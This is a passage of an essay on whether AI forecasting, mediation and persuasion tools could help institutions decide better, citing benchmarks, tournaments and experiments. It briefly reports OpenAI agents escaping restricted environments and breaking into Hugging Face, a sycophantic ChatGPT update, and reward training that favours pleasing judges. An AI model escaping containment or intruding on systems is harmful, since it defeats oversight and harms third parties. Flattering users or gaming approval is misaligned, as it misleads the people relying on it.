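The people in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute estimated statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems that keep improving are being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges the weakness and planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term.

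*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), describes a different problem. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the current market price before answering them. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 did worse than the price they were given. None reliably beat it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Their equal scores on these questions may mainly reflect skill at judging when to keep the given price.

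Earlier claims of parity had a more basic weakness because they relied on questions that had already resolved. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* reported that its system matched superforecasters on two rounds of such questions from ForecastBench. An AI system that searches the web for old articles can find the answers, and the developers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also tried the system on 64 live questions, too few to tell whether it was as accurate as the market.

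The forecasting site Metaculus ran live contests between a team of its top forecasters and a team of the best bots. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which brings together eleven of the site's analyses, the humans won all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025 by about 9 to 20 points on the site's scale, with the largest gap in the last contest. In May 2026, the top forecasters were still ahead of individual bots, and a straight-line projection had simple bots overtaking them around June 2027.

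AI systems then won a major open tournament nine months before that projected date. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026. Hundreds of entrants answered questions on topics such as oil prices and restrictions on data centres. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 building the winning bot. Luck could explain one surprising winner more easily than AIs taking three of the top five places. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered only about four months.

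Stories of profits from AI forecasting are weaker evidence. A developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme case, and people who lose small bets rarely get news coverage.

Most officials would use an AI system to help with their own forecasts rather than replace them. In a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people answered forecasting questions with help from either a GPT-4 Turbo assistant or a weaker model that gave no forecasts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the better assistant made people 24% to 28% more accurate. The researchers also built a deliberately overconfident version, which helped too. People may therefore have gained mostly from seeing any reasonable number, and the experiment does not show that they could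 tell a good assistant from a bad one.

AI forecasters are weak at predicting AI progress, the subject that matters most to the pessimists. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of that year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which works badly when progress breaks with the past. Telling an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly does not help, because it raises all its estimates without working out what would follow from faster progress.

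### What tools could have done for Japan and the infants

The Bank of Japan had already heard from prominent critics, so another correct forecast might have made no difference. But a widely trusted forecaster could still have changed what the governors stood to lose. In Alexander's invented scoring, a central banker loses 10 points for a collapse, and so loosens policy only if that gives more than a 70% chance of a boom. If people excused a banker who had followed a respected forecast, the banker would lose no points for a collapse and would loosen policy for any chance of a boom above 40%.

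But the forecast would have had to compare what would happen if the governors created more money with what would happen if they didn't. Forecasters call this a conditional question, and about a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that AI had probably not yet caught up with the best human forecasters.

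Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose half of all years are weak for the economy, and the central bank loosens policy in 80% of weak years but only 20% of strong ones. Loosening raises the chance of growth from 30% to 40% in weak years, and from 70% to 80% in strong years. Growth will follow in 48% of the years when the bank loosens and 62% of the years when it does not. A forecaster who reported those two numbers would be right, but a governor who read them as advice would keep policy tight, even though loosening raises the chance of growth in both weak and strong years.

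An AI system could avoid this by making separate forecasts for weak and strong years, and for dozens of other circumstances that no human team would have time to consider. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved position in the game, change one decision and watch what happens, which they cannot do with a real country such as Japan.

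An AI reasoning tool would have been more useful to Yudkowsky than to the governors. With access to the official figures, it could probably have found his mistake about Japan's earlier growth within minutes. It could also have prompted him to state, before the policy changed, what result would prove him right.

In the case of the infants fed on soybean oil, a randomized trial was missing, and no forecaster can supply the results of one. AI tools might have made a trial cheaper by finding eligible infants across many hospitals and drafting the paperwork, but the market would still have been too small to give a company much reason to pay for one.

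AI reasoning tools might have helped individual families sooner. Doctors outside the few specialist hospitals could apply to use Omegaven, the fish-oil feed, before its approval. If an AI assistant had alerted doctors to this, and 200 more infants a year had received Omegaven, up to 36 of them would have avoided death or a transplant. That assumes the oil caused the whole difference of 18 percentage points in the 2009 study, which is doubtful. Still, of the problems in this case, a tool could most easily have fixed the asymmetric information between hospitals.

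### Tools that change people's minds

People who have the same facts may still disagree about what to do. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues describe an AI mediator they built at Google DeepMind for such disagreements. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that it predicted the group would endorse, then revised the leading draft after the members criticised it.

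In experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, and nobody had to live with the result. The experiments also measured agreement, and a group can agree on a bad policy. The system is now old, and the *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* treat quick mediation for groups of up to 300 people as one of the more achievable tools, but mediating between two governments with armies and secrets would be much harder.

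AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds of argument, belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many participants responded to evidence that addressed their own reasons, though people often assume that conspiracy believers ignore evidence.

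Finnveden wants AI to have what he calls asymmetric persuasion, the ability to persuade people of true things much more easily than false ones. Costello and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a later set of experiments with more than 2,700 Americans. They told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief in the theory about as effectively as it lowered it. When told to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. The asymmetry therefore exists, but it depends on the instructions of whoever runs the system.

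Political persuasion shows a similar pattern. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people. Training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Persuasive AI could help a government explain a danger to voters or help a company convince them to ignore it.

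Developers can also produce misleading tools without meaning to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. People like hearing that they are right, so a developer who trains a system on users' approval may teach it to flatter. Such a system would be especially dangerous as an adviser to a president who already surrounds himself with people who agree with him.

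Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a risk that people will start relying on a mediocre tool before a better one exists, then keep using it partly because it recommends itself. Its main remedy is for outsiders to inspect how tools reach their answers and publish comparisons. Different tools may also share the same faults. If ten government departments consult ten AI advisers built on one model, agreement among the advisers is little more evidence than one adviser's opinion.

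### Whether institutions will use them

An institution that ignores good advice from people may ignore it from software too. Governments have been able to hire superforecasters for years, and Alexander writes that it is still hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously. But a forecast from a human team can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, one of the start-ups, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If cost was the main obstacle, officials should now start using forecasts widely, and if they don't, the pessimists' explanation will look more plausible.

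Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasting tools. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes the co-founder of the start-up Mantic as saying that customers already use its forecasts when making trading decisions. This is what we would expect from Yudkowsky's first cause, since a trader who acts on a better forecast earns money within weeks. Mantic has also worked for the British government, but a contract does not show that the forecasts changed any minister's decision.

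OpenAI's response to the September escape is a clearer case of an institution acting on what AI tools found. Its agents found ways out of their restricted environments, and the company fixed the flaws before it resumed training. OpenAI had its own strong reasons to want to know about the flaws, and it could check each one by trying it.

In 2015 Taiwan's government consulted the public about Uber through Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. The software grouped people who voted alike and picked out the statements that were popular in every group. Officials had agreed beforehand to use those statements as the agenda for their talks with Uber and the taxi companies, and the talks led to new rules the next year. Polis is much simpler than today's AI systems, and the officials' promise to use the results was probably at least as important as the software.

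Such promises may be easier to get early. Finnveden suggests that people may be keener to invest in new ways of finding the truth while they still expect the results to support their current beliefs. For example, a health ministry could announce that it will order protective equipment whenever a chosen forecaster puts the chance of a pandemic within a year above 5%. After an unwelcome forecast, the ministry will find it much easier to think of objections to the method.

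Officials' willingness to follow advice can matter more than the accuracy of the advice. Suppose an adviser is right about a yes-or-no decision 70% of the time, and an official deciding alone is right 50% of the time. If the official follows the advice in one case out of five, 54% of the decisions are right. A tool that makes the advice right 85% of the time raises this only to 57%. Getting the official to follow the original advice in two cases out of five raises it to 58%.

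Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, also suggests that the harder problem may be working out how to use forecasts. A minister who hears that there is a 12% chance of war still doesn't know which policy would reduce that chance. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes possible tools that would let officials explore the likely results of each option, but these tools would again face the difficulty with conditional forecasts.

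Researchers could test whether better forecasts change institutions' plans by giving half of a large group of city governments an AI forecaster and help using it. They would record every city's plans for things such as flood defences before and after the forecasts arrive. If the cities with forecasts changed their plans no more often than the others, better forecasts alone would be unlikely to fix inadequate institutions.

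### Whether they will arrive in time

AI reasoning tools can help institutions only if they become good enough some time before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. If a government needs three years to change how it makes decisions, a tool that arrives two years before the danger is too late. The evidence from 2026 is not encouraging, because forecasting ability did not arrive long before dangerous capabilities. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month.

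AI companies could adopt the tools much faster than governments, because they already have the best models and use them every day. This is one reason Finnveden wants to impress companies as well as governments early. If Holden Karnofsky is right that fairly crude safety measures might be enough, modestly better decisions at three or four companies could prevent a catastrophe even if most governments changed nothing. But adopting the tools first would also give those companies an advantage over everyone who is supposed to supervise them, so Finnveden thinks governments and opposition parties may need access at about the same time.

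The newer Forethought article predicts that AI will do much of the work of building these tools. A philanthropist or government with enough computing power could then produce a good AI forecaster quickly, but trust would become the main obstacle because it takes time to earn. People who want institutions to rely on an AI forecaster in 2029 may have to start building its public track record well before then.

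### Questions nobody can mark

AI has become good at forecasting partly because every forecasting question eventually gets an answer. Wei Dai worries about humanity's competence at philosophical questions that may never get one, such as whether a digital mind can suffer. A developer who wants AI to help with these questions has to decide which arguments to reward, usually with only people's reactions as evidence.

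Suppose an AI system writes 100 philosophical arguments, of which 10 are sound, and human judges approve 80% of the sound arguments and 30% of the unsound ones. They would approve 8 sound arguments and 27 unsound ones, so more than three-quarters of the arguments they reward would be unsound. Training on those rewards could make the system better at pleasing the judges without making it better at philosophy. Adding AI judges would help only if they were more reliable than people, and the developer would have the same trouble finding out whether they were.

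Forethought agrees with Wei Dai that this concern is crucial and has no clear solution. People might hand power to digital minds that feel nothing, or mistreat ones that can feel, because a trusted system had given them a satisfying argument. Many moral disputes rest partly on factual ones, and AI can help people find the factual part, a modest use that avoids some of this danger. Two people who disagree about whether to let companies create a billion digital minds might discover that they mainly disagree about what would happen to those minds. They could then get forecasts on that and postpone the decision while they argued about the rest.
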